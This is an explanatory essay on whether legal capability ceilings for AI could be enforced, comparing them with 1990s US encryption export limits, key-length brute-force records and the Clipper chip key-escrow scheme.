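# Can legal ceilings on AI capability be enforced, or will they fail as encryption export limits did?

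## What a capability ceiling is and why it is compared with encryption controls

A capability ceiling is a legal limit on how much, or what kinds of things, an artificial intelligence (AI) system is able to do, regardless of who uses it or why. Members of the US Congress have begun to propose such ceilings, and critics have compared them with earlier US limits on encryption exports. For much of the 1990s, the United States limited the strength of the encryption software that its companies could sell abroad, but it had largely given up by the turn of the century. Whether limits on AI would also be largely abandoned depends a good deal on how closely an AI model resembles encryption software.

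### Models, weights and keys

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train it on an enormous number of examples instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the model's processing nodes. Weights matter legally because they fit in a file, and anyone with a copy of the file can run and alter the model.

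Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, used to train a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do this, and 50,000 such chips running continuously would need a little over three weeks. Bengio and colleagues report that, in practice, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

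Changing a finished model is far cheaper than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, such as X-ray images to make a general model better at radiology. It can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a stronger model is called distillation, and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

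Developers also differ in whether they release a model's weights. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on the owner's servers and customers send it requests over the internet, so the owner can monitor how people use it, change it or switch it off. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1. Their release is irreversible, because deleting the weights from a website will stop casual users but won't remove the copies that people have already saved.

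Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and its length is measured in binary digits, or bits. A key of *n* bits can have 2ⁿ values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all. For much of the 1990s, American rules limited most exported software to 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer testing a million keys a second could try them all in just under thirteen days, but would need about 2,300 years for a 56-bit key.

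Key length is only an upper bound on strength, because a clever attack may avoid most of the search for the key. Triple DES, an older cipher, has a 168-bit key, but a known attack cuts the work to about 2¹¹² steps. Even so, a regulator can read the key length off a product's specification, and there is no equivalent number for AI capability. Training compute is the nearest candidate, but it measures the resources used to train a model rather than what the model can do. It has also become a poorer guide to capability because, as Bengio and colleagues find, recent gains have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use.

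### Four kinds of rule

Public argument about limits on AI often runs together rules that work, and fail, in quite different ways.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill before Congress sponsored by Sanders and Casar, would set a capability ceiling by outlawing any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities at or above the human level across a broad range of tasks. The wording about modification matters because fine-tuning can bring out an ability that the finished product does not show. A new agency would also supervise the removal of particular dangerous abilities from AI systems. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, also looked beyond the abilities a model shows. It defined a "dual-use" model to include one whose developer has added safeguards to block the dangerous ability. On this view, a model that refuses to do something may still be able to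 do it. The definition survives in the *Glossary* of NTIA, the US telecommunications agency.

A built-in weakness is a flaw or hidden means of access that someone deliberately puts into a product, usually to give a government access. The standard example is the Clipper chip, a 1990s American government design that encrypted telephone calls but let the authorities decrypt them. Such a product may be secure against everyone except the holder of the hidden key, so it has no ceiling in the ordinary sense.

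An access restriction limits who may use a system without changing what the system can do. The US Commerce Department imposed one on June 12, 2026, when it required a licence before any foreign national could use two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and switched both models off for everybody.

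Finally, an input limit restricts what goes into making a system, such as chips, electricity or buildings. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that Senator Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress enacts safeguards on AI. It would not directly limit what any model can do.

Encryption policy used several of these controls. The 40-bit rule limited the strength of exported products only, so an American could buy a stronger version than a customer in Sri Lanka could. Clipper was an example of a built-in weakness. The claim that "encryption controls failed" therefore combines evidence about different kinds of control. The same caution applies to the June 2026 order, which critics now cite as a failure of AI controls in general, because it restricted access to one company's models and lasted less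 than three weeks.

### The argument from encryption

Critics rarely set the argument out in steps. In its general form it has four premises.

1. Knowledge copies freely. Once a method or a file exists, no government can keep it in one place.
2. Foreign suppliers fill the gap. Customers who cannot get the full-strength product from one country get it from another.
3. The rule binds only those who obey it. Criminals and hostile states will use whatever they can build, copy or steal.
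4. Weakened products help attackers. Honest users end up with worse protection than they could have had.

The conclusion is that a ceiling would burden law-abiding developers and their customers while leaving the dangerous ability in the world.

Cody (2026) writes in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption out of the munitions rules by 1996, once it saw that nobody could contain published mathematics. He regards a trained model as similar, since it is a file that can cross a border in seconds. Sherman (2026) claims more broadly, in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, that export controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

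In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) describes buying a CD of OpenBSD, a free operating system, while living in Sri Lanka in about 2001. It came with a T-shirt that had the complete source code of OpenBSD's version of Blowfish, an encryption method, printed on the back. The code came from Germany. If an American had written it under the old export rules, it would have counted as a weapon. An encryption program could therefore fit on a shirt, and competent people outside American jurisdiction could write one. Weeraman concludes that the controls bound only American vendors and their overseas customers, because strong encryption was already available abroad.

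For AI, the evidence on foreign suppliers is more mixed than critics suggest. Cody's main example is GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that the June order did not restrict. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and it succeeded in one of ten attempts. An earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, succeeded more often on the same test. This is good evidence that the order missed a comparable product, but OpenAI is American, so a ceiling on every American developer would have covered both companies' models. Chinese open-weight models are better evidence of foreign supply. Just Security argues that export controls are unlikely to succeed where innovation spreads through such releases and the many developers worldwide who adapt them.

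The third premise is true of every law, including the law against burglary, so it cannot support the argument alone. The argument depends on whether people who ignore the rule can get the ability without help from people who obey it, as they plainly could with encryption.

The fourth point of comparison needs some care. A short key weakens the user's own encryption, so an attacker can break it. A less capable AI model takes away a tool the defender might have used, which is a real loss, but it does not create a weakness of that kind. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports the complaint that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage. According to Cody, an Anthropic project had used the restricted technology to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software before the shutdown. If opponents establish only this loss,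 a government might still reasonably accept it for a ceiling that worked.

### The reply: chips and servers

The main reply to the comparison is that a leading AI model is much harder to make than encryption software. In the 1990s a capable programmer could write strong encryption on an ordinary computer from published papers, and federal investigators could do little more than pursue people such as Phil Zimmermann after his email encryption program had spread. To train a leading AI model, a developer has to assemble tens of thousands of scarce chips, house them in large data centres and run them for weeks before there is a file to copy. Each of those steps gives a government something to inspect, license or refuse.

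Cody concedes that chips are heavy and come from a small number of producers, and that limits on the machines that print the finest circuits have slowed China's acquisition of advanced computing power. He denies that this helps control a trained model, which has no physical weight. He is right about existing models that have left their owners' control. However, a ceiling largely governs models that nobody has built yet, and to build those, developers must first obtain the hardware. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, lists the bottlenecks as chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and technical know-how (FDD 2025). It claims that well-designed controls on these delay and degrade a rival's AI, not that they prevent it.

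Another part of the reply concerns where models run. Leading American models mostly sit on servers in the United States, and their weights never leave the country. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology." A customer of a hosted model has no file to copy or print on a shirt, as people once did with encryption code, and the owner can withdraw the service in an afternoon, as Anthropic showed in June.

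Each of these has a weakness. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) observes that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and designs, without excessive computing power, and that export controls did not stop DeepSeek from producing highly competitive models. Distillation also lets followers catch up cheaply, although Bengio and colleagues point out that it needs a stronger model to learn from and so cannot directly push the frontier forward. Hosting no longer protects a model once someone steals or publishes its weights. No weight theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but research cited by Bengio and colleagues suggests that data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Reddie adds that policing access to a hosted service may prove harder than policing software, because the provider has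 to judge users and their intentions.

The encryption argument therefore fits published models quite well, as the reply does leading hosted models. But capabilities move from hosted models to published ones. When someone publishes weights that match last year's best hosted model, anyone can download capabilities that had been scarce. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year on prominent tests. A ceiling that relied on scarcity would therefore work only for a limited time, unless it also governed what developers may publish and applied to developers abroad.

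### Four tests for a limit

A key length and a ban on superintelligence are very different limits, but the same four tests apply to both.

Lawmakers must be able to specify the limit clearly enough that a developer knows which side of it a product falls on. The encryption limit of "no more than 40 bits" easily meets this requirement. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, tried to define "intrusion software", but the definition also covered legitimate tools that security testers use. After an outcry, Cody writes, the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule.

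A capability ceiling is harder to verify than a limit on encryption key length. An inspector can count the bits in a key, but checking an AI model requires finding out the most it can do. A disappointing test result may mean only that the testers fell short at elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities.

A product that complies when it is sold may stop complying after a user fine-tunes it. A rule that holds in one country may also have little effect once a foreign developer offers the same capability.

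Can society tolerate the harm a ceiling does? A ceiling can prevent useful work, take a tool away from defenders, and affect people it was never meant to cover. The June order named foreign nationals, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes it as tantamount to a blanket ban that also locked out American users.

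## The limit on exported key lengths, and why it was dropped

The United States controlled encryption exports for about fifty years. The 40-bit limit that critics of AI controls cite came late in that period, in 1992, and relaxed much stricter rules.

### Munitions licences and the 40-bit deal

The State Department licensed exports of munitions, meaning weapons and other military goods, while the Commerce Department licensed exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption were governments, so officials classified all encryption as a munition. They kept that classification long after banks and computer companies had come to need encryption.

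Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain why it mattered which list a product was on. Exporting a product on State's munitions list required an individual licence that named the product and the customer. Approval could take weeks or months, and a company that sold through resellers often didn't know its final customers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised State on encryption. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress ordered, describes the easier rules for products on the Commerce list. Unlike State, Commerce had to decide within 120 days, had to consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent elsewhere, and could be taken to court if it refused a licence.

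From 1983 the government loosened these rules in small steps. It exempted products that only check a user's identity, and banking products of any strength. The 1992 arrangement also eased the rules for mass-market software. According to Diffie and Landau, the NSA and Commerce made the deal with RSA Data Security, which owned the ciphers RC2 and RC4. A program that used either cipher with a 40-bit key could move to the Commerce list after a short test. State sent the vendor some data and a random key, and the vendor encrypted the data with its product and returned the result. The product passed if the result was correct.

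A further condition was that the user must not be able to alter the encryption or the way the program handled keys. Officials also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but had a "socket" where a customer could add it, though the National Research Council points out that the regulations didn't mention such products. The Sanders and Casar bill takes a similar approach, covering AI systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden abilities. In both cases the regulator has to judge what a customer might do with a product after the sale.

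The Council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and concluded that the number was most likely a political compromise. Diffie and Landau doubt that it pleased anyone. In 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit message by brute force in about a month, so the key was too short to protect product plans or personnel files.

### What a key search cost

The crudest method is to try every key, which cryptographers call brute force. On average the right key turns up halfway through. The numbers of possible keys are:

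- 40 bits: 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹²
- 56 bits: 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, which is 65,536 times as many
- 128 bits: 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸

In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, decrypted a session from the exportable version of Netscape's web browser, which used 40-bit RC4 encryption. Someone had posted the session on a mailing list as a challenge. Doligez used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three French institutions, and found the key in eight days after trying just over half the possible keys. Clayton reports in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* that Doligez tried an average of 850,000 keys a second, and that another group found the same key at almost the same time.

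According to *WhiSSLing in the Dark* (1995), Netscape replied that the computing time had cost around $10,000 and that the next message would take another eight days. This was a reasonable argument for credit card numbers, which thieves could get more cheaply in other ways. But the price soon fell. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same job in eight days on one graphics computer that cost $83,000. If the machine lasted three years, eight days of its time cost about $600.

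A year later RSA Data Security set public contests to break encryption at different key lengths. In *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, Goldberg (1997) announced that he had solved the 40-bit contest in three and a half hours. The hidden message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." He had used about 250 idle machines at the University of California, Berkeley, which together tried 100 billion keys an hour, and he found the right key after trying about a third of the possible ones. Students and employees at many large institutions had similar computing power available at little cost.

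The 56-bit contests took longer. A volunteer group called Bovine, later distributed.net, spread one search over tens of thousands of machines and finished in about 250 days. The New York Times (1997) concluded that 56 bits would protect a company's earnings figures for a day but not the formula for Coca-Cola. Volunteers also attacked the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit cipher that the US government had adopted in 1977. A group called DESCHALL needed about 90 days in 1997, and distributed.net needed 39 days in early 1998. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, broke DES in 56 hours with a single purpose-built machine.

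| Search | Machines | Time to find the key | Keys per second | Time for all 2⁴⁰ keys | Time for all 2⁵⁶ keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doligez, August 1995 (40-bit) | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days | 850,000 | 15 days | 2,700 years |
| Goldberg, January 1997 (40-bit) | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours | 28 million | 11 hours | 82 years |
| Bovine, October 1997 (56-bit) | Tens of thousands of computers | About 250 days | 1.5 billion | 12 minutes | 19 months |
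| EFF, July 1998 (56-bit) | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours | 89 billion | 12 seconds | 9 days |

The last two columns only show scale, since these searches attacked different ciphers and the EFF's machine worked only on DES. At that machine's speed, searching all 128-bit keys would take about 10²⁰ years.

The government should have expected this, because in 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener had published a detailed design for a machine to break DES. According to Clayton's summary, the design work would cost $500,000, after which a $100,000 machine would find a key in 35 hours and a $1 million machine in 3.5 hours. Foreign intelligence services, and even large companies, could have afforded one.

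Public attacks became about 100,000 times faster in the three years between Doligez's search and the EFF's. Searching for a 56-bit key takes only 65,536 times as much work as searching for a 40-bit key, so the increase in speed more than offset the extra 16 bits. Much of the increase came from adding machines and designing special hardware, which nobody could repeat indefinitely. The 64-bit contest, which also began in 1997, lasted until July 2002, according to ITPro Today's *64-bit RC5 Algorithm Finally Cracked* (2002).

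A fixed key length therefore gives less protection every year, so an export limit that nobody updates becomes stricter. Tech Monitor reports that the National Research Council recommended making 56-bit DES easy to export and raising the threshold periodically as technology improved. A fixed limit on training compute would instead become more permissive over time, because better methods get more capability out of the same number of operations.

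### Separate editions and weaker defaults

Firms that wanted to export had to decide whether to make one product or two. Netscape made two editions. The one it sold in boxes in the United States and Canada offered 128-bit keys, while the one on its website, which foreigners could download, was limited to exportable strength. The download was so much more convenient that most Americans ended up with the weaker edition. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it with something stronger, but the National Research Council expected many not to bother.

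Writing a second version with a longer key was fairly cheap, but manufacturing, marketing and supporting two products cost more. American technology firms made about half their sales abroad, and Diffie and Landau add that selling a stronger version at home showed foreign customers that theirs was second best. Many firms therefore built only what they could export. The Council concluded that the controls had weakened many products sold inside the United States, where the law set no limit. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) similarly told the Council that export controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption at home.

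Some firms left encryption out of their products. Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities across a network, should have qualified for an exemption, but it could also encrypt messages. Most of the sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code, including the part the identity checks needed. One company told the Council that it had removed identity checking from a product because it expected trouble with the export rules, apparently unaware that an exemption existed.

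The makers of Lotus Notes, a program for office collaboration, found a third way to comply. Their export edition used a longer key but gave the NSA part of it. Each bit the agency already knew halved its search, so it needed much less computation than other attackers to read messages. The longer key protected foreign customers better than a 40-bit key against everyone except the American government.

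### Books, foreign firms and free software

Phil Zimmermann's email program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), used far longer keys than the export rules allowed. He meant to give it away on disks, and he told people not to use it outside the United States. Someone else posted it to an internet newsgroup, and copies went abroad. By 1993 Zimmermann was the target of a criminal investigation, which the Justice Department closed in January 1996 without charges.

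Meanwhile MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan so that buyers anywhere could turn it back into software. The government did not challenge the book. It had earlier allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, but not of a disk containing the same code. Critics asked whether officials thought terrorists couldn't type. The National Research Council was more sympathetic, because typing in a program takes time and introduces errors, and officials relied on many small obstacles of this kind, none of which had to stop everybody.

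Companies also had legal ways around the rules. An American firm could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add the encryption and resell the program from abroad. It could also work with an independent foreign company that used published methods. RSA Data Security announced a partnership to fund encryption work by Chinese government scientists.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than DES. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a product that routed a browser's traffic through its own 128-bit software where the export edition would have used 40 bits. An American export could therefore comply with the limit when it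 left the country and have strong encryption soon afterwards.

The export controls helped a foreign competitor get into internet banking. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, offered stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By the late 1990s it had half the European market, and encryption accounted for a tenth or less of its revenue.

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the count and found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. It found no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products. Few products from the 1999 list were still around. Both counts are lower bounds, so the fall from 805 foreign products to 546 is little evidence of how much foreign encryption existed. The later survey also provides little evidence about the effect of the 1990s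 limit, which had ended sixteen years before. It is more relevant to today's proposals for built-in weaknesses, because users who want to avoid a weakened American product still have plenty of alternatives.

Schneier and colleagues also go too far when they write that the 1999 survey showed export restrictions had done nothing to reduce availability abroad. A count of products can show that foreigners were able to make strong encryption, but not how many products would have existed without the controls, or how many people used those that did. Hoffman and colleagues received part of their funding from Americans for Computer Privacy, and they themselves suggested that economists should examine what was driving the growth.

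The government first said that foreign encryption products didn't exist and then, after surveys found hundreds, that they were no good. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, dismissed this as nonsense. The National Research Council did find serious flaws in some foreign products when it read their brochures and manuals. One British program accepted a one-character key, and an Israeli one came with a "super-password" that the vendor supplied. But the Council had no reason to think that comparable American products were any better.

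### From 56 bits to no general limit

In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved export control of most commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The officials who had handled it at State moved too, so the change seemed smaller in practice than on paper. For 1997 and 1998, firms could export 56-bit DES if they promised to develop products with key recovery, which lets someone other than the user retrieve the key. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, they had to submit a plan for building and marketing such products. The government wanted a way to read encrypted messages. It had already sought one through the Clipper chip, which found few takers, and now it was offering firms a higher key-length limit in exchange for building one in.

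The bargain ended before its two years were up. In September 1998, two months after the EFF had broken DES in 56 hours, the administration made 56-bit products easier to export generally. By then, Diffie and Landau write, customers around the world had come to expect 128 bits. Using a long key took no more computing than using a short one, so customers were largely unmoved by technical arguments that 56 bits matched the rest of a system's security.

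The administration also tried to get other countries to control encryption exports. In 1998 it persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to exempt mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied that members would control longer keys, though each country could still decide for itself. Then a report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, an American and British-led interception network, and many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying on their companies. Governments that had disagreed about encryption now agreed that they needed protection from American intelligence, and in June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and close trading partners.

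By 1999, a bill to free encryption exports had passed all five House committees with jurisdiction. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that a Senate committee approved another bill that year. On September 16, 1999, before the House voted on its bill, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would loosen the rules itself. The administration thereby avoided a law that would have taken away its power to decide.

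Under the rules of January 14, 2000, key length was no longer a major test of whether a product could be exported. A firm could export a "retail" product, one that it sold widely and did not customise for each buyer, after a single government review, and could ship it if it heard nothing for thirty days. Programmers who published source code freely had only to notify the Commerce Department. Officials kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and over products for large communications networks. In July they dropped the licence requirement for exports to the European Union and nine other countries, and let firms ship there as soon as they had submitted a product for review.

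Diffie and Landau put the internet first among the causes of this retreat. It created a demand for encryption that no government could ignore, and it made software easy to send across borders. Free software made the controls harder to enforce, because it was written by loose groups of programmers in several countries rather than by a single manufacturer that a licence could bind. If an operating system left the United States without encryption, programmers abroad could easily add it. Free-speech lawsuits also threatened the controls.

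The government had also weakened its own case. It could hardly defend spying on friendly countries in public, so it talked about drug dealers, terrorists and paedophiles. Its proposals came to suit the police more than the intelligence agencies. The police wanted to read particular people's messages with a court order, while the agencies wanted to sift large volumes of foreign traffic unnoticed. The agencies then put less effort into defending the controls. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but manufacturers would not put good encryption into it while they could not export the result.

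### Whether the controls failed

The National Research Council, whose committee spoke with senior officials, found that the officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and to monitor and influence what American companies were building. That was a more modest aim than keeping strong encryption out of foreign hands for good, which the government plainly failed to do. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign communications would decline in the long run whatever they did.

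Delay was valuable because an intelligence agency intercepts far more traffic than it can keep, and its equipment has a fraction of a second to record or discard each message. While few people use encryption, an encrypted message stands out and is worth storing. If many people use it, even with weak keys, the equipment can no longer sort the traffic. A machine that tested 40-bit keys as fast as the EFF's machine tested DES keys would need about six seconds to break the average message. That would barely slow the surveillance of one suspect, but a million messages would take more than ten weeks.

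This also explains the pursuit of Zimmermann, which would make little sense if the aim was to keep PGP from ever leaving the country. The Council thought that two copies of a good program abroad posed no plausible threat to national security, while 20 million might. The policy could therefore tolerate leaks as long as encryption did not come into routine use. Some proposed limits on AI, such as those meant to prevent mass fraud, could also tolerate leaks. A ceiling meant to stop one group from building a biological weapon could not, because a single copy of a model's weights might be enough. The export limits did delay the spread of encryption, but that success is less encouraging for a ceiling of this kind.

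The Council thought the controls had caused a delay, to a "nontrivial" extent. American firms made more than half the world's information technology sales, and the controls clearly limited what they could sell abroad. Foreign firms had not filled the gap with ordinary programs that had encryption built in. Most foreign products were separate security tools, which people found less convenient and used less. A 1996 study by Commerce and the NSA had found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign manufacturer. Hoffman's 805 products do not contradict this, since a product can be available and still have few users.

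Americans were free to use strong encryption but seldom did so either, perhaps because people everywhere cared little about security. The Council judged that indifference and the export controls were probably both responsible for the low use. The United States is a poor comparison, though, because the controls had also weakened the products sold there.

The length of the delay depends on the product. DES became a federal standard in 1977, and American firms could not export it freely until 1998, though for much of that time few ordinary programs would have included it anyway. Web browsers give a better measure. Netscape was selling 128-bit encryption to Americans by February 1996, but most foreign customers could not get it until the rules changed in January 2000, a delay of about four years. Diffie and Landau write that the policy "succeeded for forty" of its fifty years. They add that encryption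 still protected only a tiny share of the world's communications after the limit was dropped. It was expensive to install and of little use until nearly everyone had it, so some of the apparent delay would have happened without any rule.

Nobody has published a figure for how much the delay helped intelligence agencies. Major powers used their own ciphers, which the controls could not affect, so the benefit must have come mostly from smaller states, companies and individuals who relied on commercial products. The harm is nearly as hard to estimate. The National Research Council estimated that the affected market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year, but its uncertainty spanned a factor of more than 100. It also expected that figure to grow quickly, and the number of people who needed protection was growing quickly too, so the same delay did more harm each year.

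The government could no longer hold exports to 40 or 56 bits, but it kept its other aim and still examined many of the encryption products that American companies were about to sell abroad. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists this review before sale as one of the three principles of the new policy, along with reports after export and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and military organisations.

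## Limits built into devices: the Clipper chip, and limits that lasted

In April 1993, when American firms could export little beyond 40-bit encryption, the Clinton administration offered them a much stronger cipher, but only on a chip that let the authorities decrypt whatever it encrypted. This chip, called Clipper, had a built-in weakness rather than a capability ceiling, but both raise the same engineering problem, which is that the owner may try to remove the unwanted part and keep the rest.

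### How the chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES. Blaze (2011), then a researcher at AT&T, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The government persuaded AT&T to recall it and sell a version with the Clipper chip instead. In return, the government agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices.

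The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published the design as a government standard, the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). According to the standard, the chip used Skipjack, a secret NSA-designed cipher with 80-bit keys. A machine as fast as the one that broke DES in 1998 would need about 430,000 years to try every 80-bit key.

Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key, called the unit key. The government kept every unit key in two parts, one with NIST and the other with a division of the Treasury. These two "escrow agents" had to combine their parts to produce the key, and either part alone revealed nothing about it.

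At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a new session key to encrypt the conversation. Each chip also produced a Law Enforcement Access Field, a string of 128 bits that travelled with the call. It contained:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the session key, encrypted with the unit key (80 bits)
- a checksum, which is a number calculated from the session key and other data so that the receiving chip could detect a false or damaged field (16 bits)

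The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all compatible chips shared. To listen to a call, the police would:

1. Record the call and its access field.
2. Decrypt the field with the family key and read the serial number.
3. Send the serial number, with proof of legal authority, to both escrow agents, who would each return their part of the unit key.
4. Combine the parts and use the unit key to decrypt the session key.
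5. Decrypt the call with the session key.

Because the unit key never changed, it would also open the other calls made from the same telephone.

### A checksum that was too short

A user who wanted Skipjack without the wiretap might leave out the access field. To prevent this, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could check only the field's checksum and could not verify that the encrypted session key was genuine.

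*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that this check was too weak. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has a one in 65,536 chance of passing. A sender could test random strings on their own chip until one passed, then send it in place of the real field. The other party's chip would accept it, but the police would find only random bits where the session key should have been.

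The NSA had lent Blaze a prototype computer card containing a relative of the Clipper chip, and he tried this on it. Each test took about 38 milliseconds, so 65,536 tests took about 42 minutes. Sixty cards working together would need less than 45 seconds on average.

Few people would wait 42 minutes for a telephone call to connect, so the finding did little to weaken wiretapping of AT&T's telephones. It mattered more for email and stored files, where the search could run in the background. Two people who both wanted to avoid the wiretap could more easily modify their software to work without sending the field at all. NIST (1994) replied that the technology met its basic objective of secure communication that the police could still tap lawfully. That was a fair defence of the telephones, but the government also intended the cards for email and file encryption.

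A 32-bit checksum would have fixed the forgery problem, because one card would have needed a little over five years to complete the search. The field had no room for a longer checksum, but Blaze suggested that it could carry only 64 bits of the session key and leave the police to find the other 16 by trial and error. He thought the two-party problem was much harder to fix, because the wiretapper takes no part in the call and can do little to protect its interests once the devices are on sale. A regulator who relies on a built-in limit is in much the same position, and has to anticipate, before the product leaves the factory, what owners will try.

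### Why hardly anyone bought it

In its notice adopting the standard, NIST (1994) stated that public use was voluntary and that the administration would not propose laws to limit encryption. Criminals could therefore buy other encryption products or use free software such as PGP. The government could only hope that its own purchases would make Clipper so common that criminals would use it without thinking.

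That never happened. Only AT&T made a full product, and its telephones cost more than $1,000 each. By then software could encrypt messages at almost no extra cost, but Clipper needed a special chip. The expense was hard to avoid because the scheme depended on keeping the Skipjack cipher secret inside tamper-resistant hardware. If the NSA had published it, anyone could have written a version without the access field.

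Secrecy also made Clipper hard to trust. Seven federal organisations, 19 industry groups and 213 individuals complained to NIST that the government had not announced the details of the system. The administration had presented easier export as one of Clipper's main attractions, but foreign customers had the most reason to refuse it because two American agencies held the keys.

Blaze thinks that his discovery may have hastened Clipper's end but that escrow would have failed anyway. The evidence supports him, since hardly anyone used the chip and so few people needed to defeat it. Clipper is good evidence that products with a voluntary weakness sell badly, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a government required such a weakness in a product people already wanted.

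### The argument over escrow

After Clipper, a group of cryptographers examined whether any such scheme could be safe. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998, updating their 1997 report) began with what governments wanted, which was for police to have access to all encrypted data within two hours, at any time of day, without the user's knowledge. Somebody would therefore have to keep extremely sensitive keys within easy reach for years.

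A corrupt employee could sell those keys, and anyone who stole them could read all the messages they protected. Splitting each key between two agents would reduce the risk but at least double the cost, and the police would still need a fast way to put the parts together. The agents would also have to verify urgent requests from any of more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies.

Escrow also conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of deleting session keys as soon as a conversation ends. Once the keys are deleted, not even the participants can decrypt a recording of the conversation, but an escrow scheme has to preserve some way to decrypt it.

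Abelson and colleagues accept that small key-recovery systems are easy to build. Many businesses already keep spare keys to their own files. But a business rarely needs the key to an old telephone call, and it has no reason to hide from an employee that it has recovered the key they use.

Most of the group returned to the subject in 2015, when American and British leaders were again asking for access. In *Keys under doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) found that the problem had become harder. Modern systems often use one temporary key to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so an official who obtained the key could forge messages as well as read them. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build and test the new access features. Intruders had already exploited the wiretapping access that governments required in telephone networks.

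The 2015 paper also raises the question of which governments would get the keys. If Britain can demand access from an American company, China can too, and French or German firms may not want a product that the United States can open. An FBI key in every phone sold in America also would not open the phones that foreign visitors bring, which are often the ones that matter in a terrorism case.

The police have a serious argument that strong encryption, unlike any ordinary lock, can keep them out permanently even when a judge has approved a search. With such approval they can already search a house, open a parcel or bug a car. David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, argued in 2015 that the country should not allow communications that the state could not read even with a warrant. James Comey, then director of the FBI, wanted engineers to design lawful access from the start instead of improvising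 it after a crime. The main alternative is for the police to break into suspects' devices, which often depends on security flaws that criminals can also use.

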